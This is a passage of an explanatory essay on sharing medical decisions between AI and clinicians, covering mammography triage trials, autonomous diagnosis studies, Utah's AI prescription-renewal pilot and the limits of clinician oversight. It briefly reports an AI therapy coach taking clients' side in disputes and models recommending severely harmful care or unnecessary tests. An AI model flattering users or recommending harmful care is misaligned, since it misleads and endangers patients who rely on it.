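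The figure of 4,000 is a value judgement, like the choice of the score that triggers a recall. If the service counted a missed cancer as a loss of 40,000, the machine could clear only exams with a probability of cancer below 1 in 15,000.

The rule also requires the machine's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often cancer is present. Among exams that it rates at 1 in 2,500, about 1 in 2,500 should turn out to show cancer. If the true figure for those exams is 1 in 500, the machine clears them because it calculates an expected loss of 1.6, when the true expected loss is 8 and sending them to the radiologists would have lowered it to 4. A program can make this mistake even if it ranks exams perfectly by suspicion, because halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. Good accuracy figures therefore do not show that a program is fit to decide which cases it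 keeps.

Calibration can also fail when software moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past exams from England's National Health Service, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. The system then ran at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new exams differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. If the system had already been clearing patients, the old threshold would have cleared the wrong number.

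Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, an early medical version of deferral, as a way to choose between an AI system's opinion and a clinician's. CoDoC learns from past cases the levels of AI confidence at which clinicians were more accurate. On past exams from a British breast screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. In an earlier study, *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a program judged the X-rays on which it was confident, just over half of them, and a group of radiologists judged the rest together. The combination was more accurate than the program or the radiologists alone.

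Later work has mostly added options. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and software at recognising early scarring of the liver. Dividing the scans accordingly meant that radiologists did not have to read 74–92% of them. *Learning to Defer with Guidance* lets the program pass a case on with or without its own advice. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets a language model ask for more information before it decides or defers. That study used invented cases. Because no clinically validated standard exists for when deferring is right, it had to count every deferral as a case without a decision, neither right nor wrong.

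### What a screening service could save

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 70 of them have cancer. Two radiologists read every exam, for a total of 20,000 readings, and at 75% sensitivity they find 52.5 cancers on average. Now suppose a program clears the 5,000 least suspicious exams, including 2 from women with cancer. The radiologists read the remaining 5,000, which include the other 68 cancer cases, so the number of readings falls to 10,000.

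If the radiologists work exactly as before, they find 75% of the 68 cancers, or 51. The service halves its readings and finds 1.5 fewer cancers. But the program can also mark suspicious areas on the exams it passes on. If the marks raise the radiologists' sensitivity to 80%, they find 54.4 cancers, more than before with half the readings. At a sensitivity of about 77%, they find as many as before. In this example, patients benefit mostly from the help radiologists get with the exams they still read, while clearing exams mainly saves time.

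### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on dividing screening work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the AI group, software scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of exams went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, which fits the 44% fall in reading work that Sánchez reports.

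The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the results ruled out an increase of more than 18%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

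Sensitivity rose mainly because screening with AI found more cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Because women were assigned at random, both groups probably began with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found with AI would otherwise have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it cannot show whether finding these extra cancers did more good than harm.

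The MASAI trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It tested the sorting of exams and the marks on the images together, so the contribution of each is unknown. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every exam. MASAI is good evidence for giving low-scoring exams less human attention, but it did not test having the software read them alone.

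### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal. If a radiologist judged an exam clear but the software found it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the radiologist where to look again. Radiologists gave a first opinion before seeing any alert, which should limit automation bias.

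Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number of women. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in AI-group exams that the software had tagged as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This resembles the invented example, in which help with the suspicious exams more than makes up for the cancers lost among the cleared ones. But this is only a calculation, and radiologists who knew they would never see the cleared exams might read the others differently.

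PRAIM is also weaker evidence than MASAI, because the 119 radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to get through the exams tagged as normal quickly, then returned to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore had more of the easy exams, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Before they corrected for this, the cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. More than half of the reported gain depends on the correction, although the gain remained under several alternative methods. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

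More than half of the corrected gain in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Follow-up on interval cancers should help show how much the earlier detection benefits patients.

Averaging these studies would be a mistake. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compared MASAI with a Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of the two readers and a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader. It calculated a pooled result but advised against using it because the studies addressed different questions. A hospital needs evidence about the division of work it plans to adopt.

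### Deciding when the clinician steps in

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a rule based on both the clinician's confidence and the machine's. Ramesh and colleagues report that, under this rule, AI would read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. The proposal draws on a trial of 227 radiologists in which AI help did not improve average accuracy. Help worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

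One difficulty with this proposal is that once the AI has settled the cases it is confident about, clinicians are left with the ones it is unsure about, where its advice did harm. The proposal makes more sense with two confidence thresholds. Above the higher one, the AI settles the case. Between the two, it advises clinicians who are unsure but leaves the decision to them, and below the lower one it gives no advice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, recommend a similar arrangement, with two thresholds and a grey zone between them. They want hospitals to fix in advance what the AI sees first, which cases go to a clinician and what triggers an override, and then to test whether the team does better than either party alone.

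Other proposals leave more of the work to the machine. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, describe a pathway for prostate MRI in which the AI makes the final diagnosis when it is highly confident that there is no significant cancer, and a radiologist reads every other scan. The paper is a legal case study and reports no patient data, but it cites a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from such sorting. In screening, the workload might be cut by half or more. Men who have a prostate scan usually have some reason for concern already, so fewer of the scans are plainly normal.

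Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that a machine decide first, as a trial court does, and that a human expert review the decision only if someone appeals. Their examples include the allocation of organs and fertility care. The reviewer could consider facts that are hard to put into numbers, and clinicians would spend no time on decisions that nobody disputes.

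Appeals work only if the person harmed can tell that something may have gone wrong. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a drug knows about the refusal and has reason to object. If software wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, she has no reason to appeal until she finds a lump. Review on appeal therefore suits payment disputes much better than screening. It also favours people with more time, money and confidence, who are more likely to challenge a decision.

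In mental health, some companies already let AI talk to patients while clinicians supervise from a distance. Grow Therapy, an American company, offers people an AI coach between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 conversations. Clinicians could not have read them all, and the researchers argue that relying on them to try would have been unsafe, because people's attention fades when they watch for rare events.

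The company instead tells the coach what it must not do, such as diagnose, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis. A separate language model checks every message for signs of danger. If it detects active suicidal thoughts, for example, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the person's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation. Clinicians review safety alerts first, then read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations than of the rest, which they sample at random.

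This review led to corrections. Clinicians noticed that the system was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the threshold. They also found the coach taking clients' side in disputes instead of helping them reflect. Three of the five authors work for the company. They report that clients sounded more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but this figure comes from automated scoring and does not show that anyone's mental health improved.

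### Cases that nobody looks at again

The most serious objection to dividing the work by case is that a patient whom the machine wrongly clears gets no second look. A radiologist who read the exam after the software would have some chance of catching the mistake, which otherwise stays hidden until the patient falls ill. One program may also serve hundreds of clinics, and would then miss the same kind of tumour in all of them.

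The software misses some tumours. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the system used in MASAI on past exams from Norway. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. MASAI's rule would have sent the exams of the other interval cancers to a single reader. But human readers had missed all of these cancers too, and some may not have been visible at the time, so sending the exams to more radiologists would not necessarily have found them.

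Random sampling like Grow Therapy's is a possible remedy, but it works poorly when errors are rare. In the screening example, the 5,000 cleared exams contain 2 cancers. If radiologists reread a random tenth of those exams, the sample would contain 0.2 cancers on average, and they would find 0.15. The service would have to screen about 67,000 women before it could expect to find one cancer this way. Matching screening results to later diagnoses, as MASAI did, would reveal far more, but a fault could go unnoticed for two years while the software went on clearing patients.

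A human's second look can also be cursory. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged as normal, against 30 seconds on exams without a tag. They found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 of the normal-tagged exams. In the control group, both radiologists used ordinary software, and the radiologists there found cancer in about 1 in 4,300 of the exams that the AI rated as normal. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, but the tag may have made radiologists less careful. If so, patients would lose less than it seems if those readings were removed, though they might be better off with a careful reading than a hurried one.

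### Only the hard cases left

Critics also say that if machines take the easy cases, clinicians are left with the hard ones, which is only partly true of screening. In the example, the share of exams with cancer rises from 1 in 143 to 1 in 74, so the radiologists would still see mostly healthy women. Seeing cancer more often might even help them stay alert.

But the remaining exams take longer. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group averaged 39 seconds on an exam tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. The normal-tagged exams made up 59% of the group's exams but only about 46% of its reading time. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the drop in exams would leave the remaining radiologists with too little time for each one. Easy exams may also give a reader some rest between difficult ones, and trainees learn from them what normal looks like.

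The deferral rule can account for tiredness, since a tired clinician has a higher expected loss. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used a large collection of chest X-rays to simulate a radiologist whose accuracy changed over the working week. Its program passed more cases to the radiologist when they were fresh and kept more as they tired, whereas an ordinary deferral program passed on nearly the same share throughout. This follows the rule correctly, but whether a human reads a patient's X-ray could then depend on the hour of the appointment, so a hospital might do better to give the radiologist a break.

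## The case for letting AI handle some decisions alone

A deferral rule still sends doubtful cases to a clinician, but supporters of autonomous AI would hand over whole tasks, such as making a diagnosis or renewing a prescription. Robert Wachter calls care from AI alone medicine's "economy class" and ranks it below care from AI-aided physicians, while the boldest supporters think AI alone is better.

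### The argument in *JAMA*

In August 2026 *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Two of its four authors work at the University of Pennsylvania: Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. The other two have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

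Their argument has four steps:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skills.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, it is also better than a physician and AI together.
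4. Autonomous AI will therefore probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Emanuel explained the third step in an interview, Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), saying that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. This is surprising because a second check would seem only to help.

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 10 wrong. A doctor who reviews them all corrects half of its errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers, so she fixes 5 cases and spoils about 100. If the AI had got 1,000 cases wrong, the same doctor would have fixed 500 and spoiled 90. At these rates, her review reduces the total number of errors only if the AI is right less than about 98% of the time. If she wrongly overruled 10% of its correct answers, that threshold would fall to about 83%.

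So the third step depends on both how good the AI is and how often doctors overrule good advice. The argument relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments as evidence that people do this often enough to matter. The example also counts all errors equally, but a doctor who spoils ten minor decisions and stops one fatal overdose has probably done more good than harm.

The case for letting AI decide alone excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). It also leaves surgery, childbirth and other physical work to people.

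### The evidence for the five tasks

The table gives one comparison for each task, taken from those cited in epocrates and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

| Task | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Expert physicians approved of how Google's AMIE took the medical history in 85% of cases, and of how physicians did in 50% | 159 scenarios with actors, by text chat |
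| Diagnosis | OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases; 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset | Complex cases, in writing |
| Choosing tests | A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost | 56 difficult cases; the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| Treatment | AMIE prescribed appropriately in 90% of cases, physicians in 37% | The same 159 scenarios |
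| Chronic disease | Patients reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, and in more than 56 days with usual care | A randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes |

Only the insulin trial treated real patients. Its result may owe as much to availability as to judgement, because software can adjust a dose every day and a clinic usually can't. In the Microsoft comparison, doctors also couldn't use the resources they normally turn to when they are stuck. In October 2026 Microsoft reported a smaller but still large advantage for a newer tool, which was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

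This evidence is also dated. As epocrates points out, newer models have replaced GPT-4, o1-preview and o3, so the results probably understate what AI can do now.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

One of the largest comparisons is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). *Science* published the final version in April 2026, under a title without the word "superhuman". The researchers ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, five of them on written cases.

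In one experiment, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 notoriously hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On the 70 cases where researchers could compare it with the older GPT-4, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4, which supports the claim that AI is improving quickly. In a second experiment, on 20 teaching cases, o1-preview earned a perfect score for explaining its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. In another, it did about as well as GPT-4 at estimating how likely a disease is before and after a test.

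The remaining two written experiments produced the most quoted numbers. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) includes a table of the scores from the published version. The model scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians, and 89% for management (deciding what to do next), compared with 34% for physicians. The diagnostic comparison used six cases, and in the earlier version the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The management comparison used five cases. The physicians' scores came from previous studies.

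The qualified doctors' score of 34% may partly reflect how the answers were marked. Graders used a checklist, so an answer that listed every sensible step could beat a shorter one from a doctor who would have done the same things. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". Peter Brodeur has himself said that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can harm patients (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). A checklist that rewards thoroughness could leave that fault unpenalised or even give points for it.

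The sixth experiment is better evidence because it used real, unedited records. The researchers randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave the model what the records contained at three points: on arrival, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission. Two internal medicine physicians read the same text. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians marked the lists without being told who or what had written them, and could hardly ever tell whether a list came from the model or a physician.

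On arrival, when the records contained the least information, the model's list included the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67% of the 76 cases. The two physicians did so in 55% and 50%, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The gap between the model and the better physician was nine patients, and it narrowed as more information came in. In the earlier version of the study, which counted 79 cases, the model scored 79.7% on admission and the physicians scored 75.9% and 68.4%.

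The test was fair to both sides, but it differed from emergency care in ways that matter when deciding whether AI can act alone. Everyone worked from text, so nobody examined the patient or looked at a scan. A nurse had written the arrival notes, and by the later stages the records included the treating doctor's reasoning. The sample also contained only patients whom the hospital later admitted. An emergency department has to send most people home safely, and the study cannot show how often the model would have diagnosed serious illness in someone who was fine. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the study did not analyse where the model fails, or for which patients.

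Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, does not think it supports replacing doctors. In Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he describes the technology as more like "a second set of eyes". He says the models do well with information that a physician has gathered or a patient tells them, but not with the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice, or phoning someone who might know more.

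### Newer simulations

Two studies published in *Nature* in 2026, both summarised in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, tested more of that investigation. Liévin and colleagues had actors play patients over several visits in 100 scenarios. Judges found the management plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases with Google's AI and 72% with primary care physicians, who had to use an unfamiliar text chat. Ferber and colleagues built a simulated emergency department from old hospital records, in which the AI had to question the patient and order tests. The AI diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly and requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures. Ten physicians diagnosed 78.1% correctly and requested 38.3% of the procedures.

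The patients' answers in Ferber's simulation came from discharge summaries. Doctors write those after they know the diagnosis, so the simulated patients may have mentioned relevant details more reliably than real patients would.

The same source describes an evaluation in which AI did less well. NOHARM tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. The worst model made recommendations that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on other medical benchmarks, so a health service can't assume that the model best at diagnosis is also the safest. In another 2026 study, reported by M3 Global Research, Rao and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready to make decisions alone, in part because they settle on a diagnosis too early when several are possible.

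### Can AI get the facts from a patient?

Wachter agrees with much of the *JAMA* article. He accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may hinder it. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it read a clinical summary.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered in a post that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness. A participant might read that the patient had the worst headache of her life and tell the AI about a "bad headache", but a woman who really had that headache would be unlikely to describe it that way. The criticism is reasonable, but Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely on AMIE to show that AI takes a better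 history than doctors do, and AMIE's patients were actors too.

Their stronger evidence is a study of 461 real visits by Zeltzer and colleagues. An AI system questioned each patient in a structured online chat and recommended a treatment. A physician then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendation. Judges rated the AI's recommendations above the physicians'. (Having access to a recommendation doesn't mean reading it, so this is not clean evidence that doctors spoiled good advice.)

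Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes the limits of what appears to be the same study. The visits were to a virtual urgent care clinic, mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, yet the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. A clinic that used it would still need a doctor for those patients, which is closer to deferring some cases to a physician than to replacing the physician.

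### Eye screening

Autonomous AI already has one well-established medical use, the diabetic eye screening that Abramoff and colleagues wrote about. *The stethoscope becomes a co-pilot* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, a system for this screening, in 2018. It was the first autonomous AI the agency cleared.

The task suits a machine unusually well. The system looks for one disease in one kind of photograph, and a specialist can check its answers against a known standard. Anyone who tests positive then sees a doctor. The disease usually advances slowly, so the next routine screening may catch a case the system missed.

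Few of these advantages apply to the five tasks in the *JAMA* article. A chatbot that asks about chest pain has to distinguish between hundreds of possible causes, some of which can kill within hours. IDx-DR shows that regulators and doctors can accept a machine's unreviewed diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that a general-purpose model could safely make many kinds of diagnosis.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

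Utah is testing a programme between those extremes. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first in the country with state approval to let AI take part legally in such decisions.

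State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to renew prescriptions on its own. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew a drug on an approved list for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has prescribed it before. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

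A patient first verifies her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose, then checks a national prescription network for anything more recent. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It must also send the state monthly reports that include how often its physicians agree with the AI.

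Under the agreement, patients can still sue the company, but the state promises not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, even if they never deal with the patient. A prescription could then carry the name of a physician who had not thought about it, which Parsons and Rodman would not call ownership.

In the first phase of Doctronic's prescription renewal programme in Utah, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The published results are therefore for AI with human oversight. Some news reports say the programme renews prescriptions without a doctor, but that is planned for later phases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*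 that doctors are still involved but "the AI is still doing all the work".

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations at first and 97% after a second review, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those at first and about 22 after the second review. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, so not every disagreement was the AI's mistake.

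However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious harm and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. This is only partly reassuring, because even after 300 renewals without serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 renewals without a case.

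In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the state's AI prescription pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By July the board wanted the pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. One dispute was over whether the AI should have to see the patient's full health record, which could show problems that a photograph of a pill bottle can't, such as failing kidneys. In May the state published a memo weighing that requirement against how little information clinicians often have when they renew a prescription, and it later tightened the rules on records and continuity of care.

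Renewals are still a sensible place to begin. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 physicians, 55% said the decision to extend an existing treatment was a suitable first use for prescribing AI. Fewer than 2% could think of no suitable use. Two other companies in Utah's programme are less cautious, and their plans include having AI write first prescriptions for acne.

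### Better scores and better care

The physician Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that none of this shows that patients would be healthier. Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring them. Hospitals measured processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, because they expected good processes to produce good outcomes. This was sometimes true, but some widely used measures had little evidence behind them, and others missed things like trust and unintended harm. Taking a history and choosing a test are also processes, so doing them well may not improve outcomes.

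His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. A decision-support system based on a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as before. The trial shows that better documentation does not always lead to better outcomes for patients. It does not test autonomous AI, though, because clinicians still made the decisions, and Emanuel could argue that their involvement was why outcomes did not improve.

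Emanuel accepts that the evidence from real care is thin. He attributes this to approval, liability and payment rules, which make it hard to test AI working alone on patients. He is partly right, but Utah has shown that a state can suspend some of its rules for a trial. So far the state has no robust evidence that patients benefit, because it has left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

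### More than a set of tasks

The AMA's objection would remain even if the scores did predict outcomes. John Whyte told Owens that physicians have to stay in the loop because "we're talking about the delivery of health care to people". The AMA regards care as more than a series of answers to separate questions. Someone has to weigh a patient's diabetes against their knee pain and notice that they are frightened.

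Wachter compares replacing doctors with AI to replacing a hotel doorman with an automatic door. The hotel may find out only later that the doorman did much more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and prescribe unsuitable drugs to between 15% and 35% of older people living at home. The other things doctors contribute therefore have to outweigh their errors.

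This reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. Requiring a doctor's signature may do little except delay a refill for a patient whose blood pressure pills run out on a Friday, but a patient deciding about chemotherapy needs to discuss it with a doctor. The reply is also based only on doctors' errors, and nobody yet knows how many errors an autonomous system would make with the same patients.

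### Where there is no doctor

Delay can harm patients too. Doctronic pointed out in its proposal to Utah that all but five of the state's counties have areas that are short of primary care physicians, and that people who run out of medicine get sicker. Without AI, these patients may go untreated.

Suppose 100 people in a rural county fall ill. A doctor would treat 85% of them correctly and AI 80%, but the doctors have time for only 60 patients. Doctors alone treat 51 people correctly, and AI alone treats 80. If the doctors see 60 patients and AI sees the other 40, the total is 83. (The example ignores the harm that wrong treatment does.)

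A shortage of doctors is therefore a good reason to use autonomous AI even if it is somewhat worse than a doctor, but only for patients whom no doctor can see. The *JAMA* article's argument works only if AI is better than a doctor. If AI treated 90% of patients correctly, giving it all 100 would mean 90 were treated correctly, compared with 87 under the mixed arrangement, and the doctors would do more good elsewhere.

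Emanuel and Wachter disagree about whether that day is close, but they and Alon Bergman have proposed licensing autonomous AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Passing an exam would not be enough, for the reason Ranji gives. Doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision before they can work alone, and the first phase of Utah's pilot is a short version of that supervised period.

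## The case against relying on a clinician's check

Emanuel and his co-authors fear that doctors who review an AI's work will make its good answers worse. Other critics worry more that doctors will approve its bad answers. They do not conclude that AI should work unsupervised, but they think developers, hospitals and regulators should make it safe because a clinician's approval is too weak a safeguard to rely on.

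Two leading medical journals published versions of this argument within a month of each other. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. That recommendation assumes that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while looking after patients, and it makes them the "final guarantors" of the software's safety. In *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than protection. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors and dentists against claims and so has an interest in where the blame falls, also warns against treating human review as the ultimate safeguard.

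A weak check may still be better than none. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and clinicians catch half of them, so 50 reach patients. But the check can do harm if other people become less careful because they rely on it. If the hospital trusts the review and buys a cheaper program that makes 300 errors, 150 reach patients, compared with 100 if it had used the better program with no review.

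American regulation already lets the clinician's check stand in for other checks. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the work of the law professor Nicholson Price, who describes how FDA guidance leaves much of the governance of AI to individual clinicians. In January 2026 the agency further loosened its oversight of decision-support software, according to KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026). Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the risk scores used in emergency departments and the generative AI used in primary care are often unregulated. A clinician may therefore be the only person checking a tool that no regulator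 has examined.

### A lump that looks harmless

The *BMJ* article opens with an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She judges a nodule, or lump, to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If a doctor accepts an AI's finding of possible cancer against her own judgement, she orders care she thinks is wrong, and the patient may have a needless biopsy and perhaps harmful treatment after it. If she overrides the AI, she has to document her reasons, justify not doing a biopsy, and reassure a patient who may now be frightened. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer is treated late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

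An invented example shows how this could affect her judgement. Suppose doctors at a clinic judge 1,000 nodules to be benign, but 10 are cancers. The AI flags 8 of the 10 cancers and 99 of the 990 harmless nodules, so it disagrees with the doctors about 107 nodules. If the doctors always accepted the flag, they would order 107 biopsies and find 8 cancers, while always overriding it would spare 99 people a biopsy but miss the 8 cancers.

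Overriding the AI may not be a bad policy for patients. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, and that most of those are small, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect survival. But a doctor who overrides the AI gets only extra paperwork in the 99 cases where she is right. In the 8 where she is wrong, the patient's lawyer will find the AI's warning in the record. A needless biopsy is much less likely to end in court. It is therefore in her interest to accept the flag, even when she believes it is mistaken, and training her to read ultrasound better would not change that.

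It would help the doctor to know that only 8 in 107 of these disagreements turn out to involve cancer. No single doctor sees enough of them to work out this rate, but the clinic or the developer could.

### Patterns that one reviewer cannot see

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that a single reviewer who is supposed to be neutral will miss some of the resulting harms.

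Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, describe a well-known case. American health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help with managing their care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future costs, as a stand-in for future needs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill White patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm too rarely identified them as needing help. The arithmetic was correct, but the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A prejudiced doctor harms her own patients, whereas this choice affected patients wherever a health system used the algorithm. (The scale can also help, since correcting one algorithm is easier than correcting thousands of doctors.)

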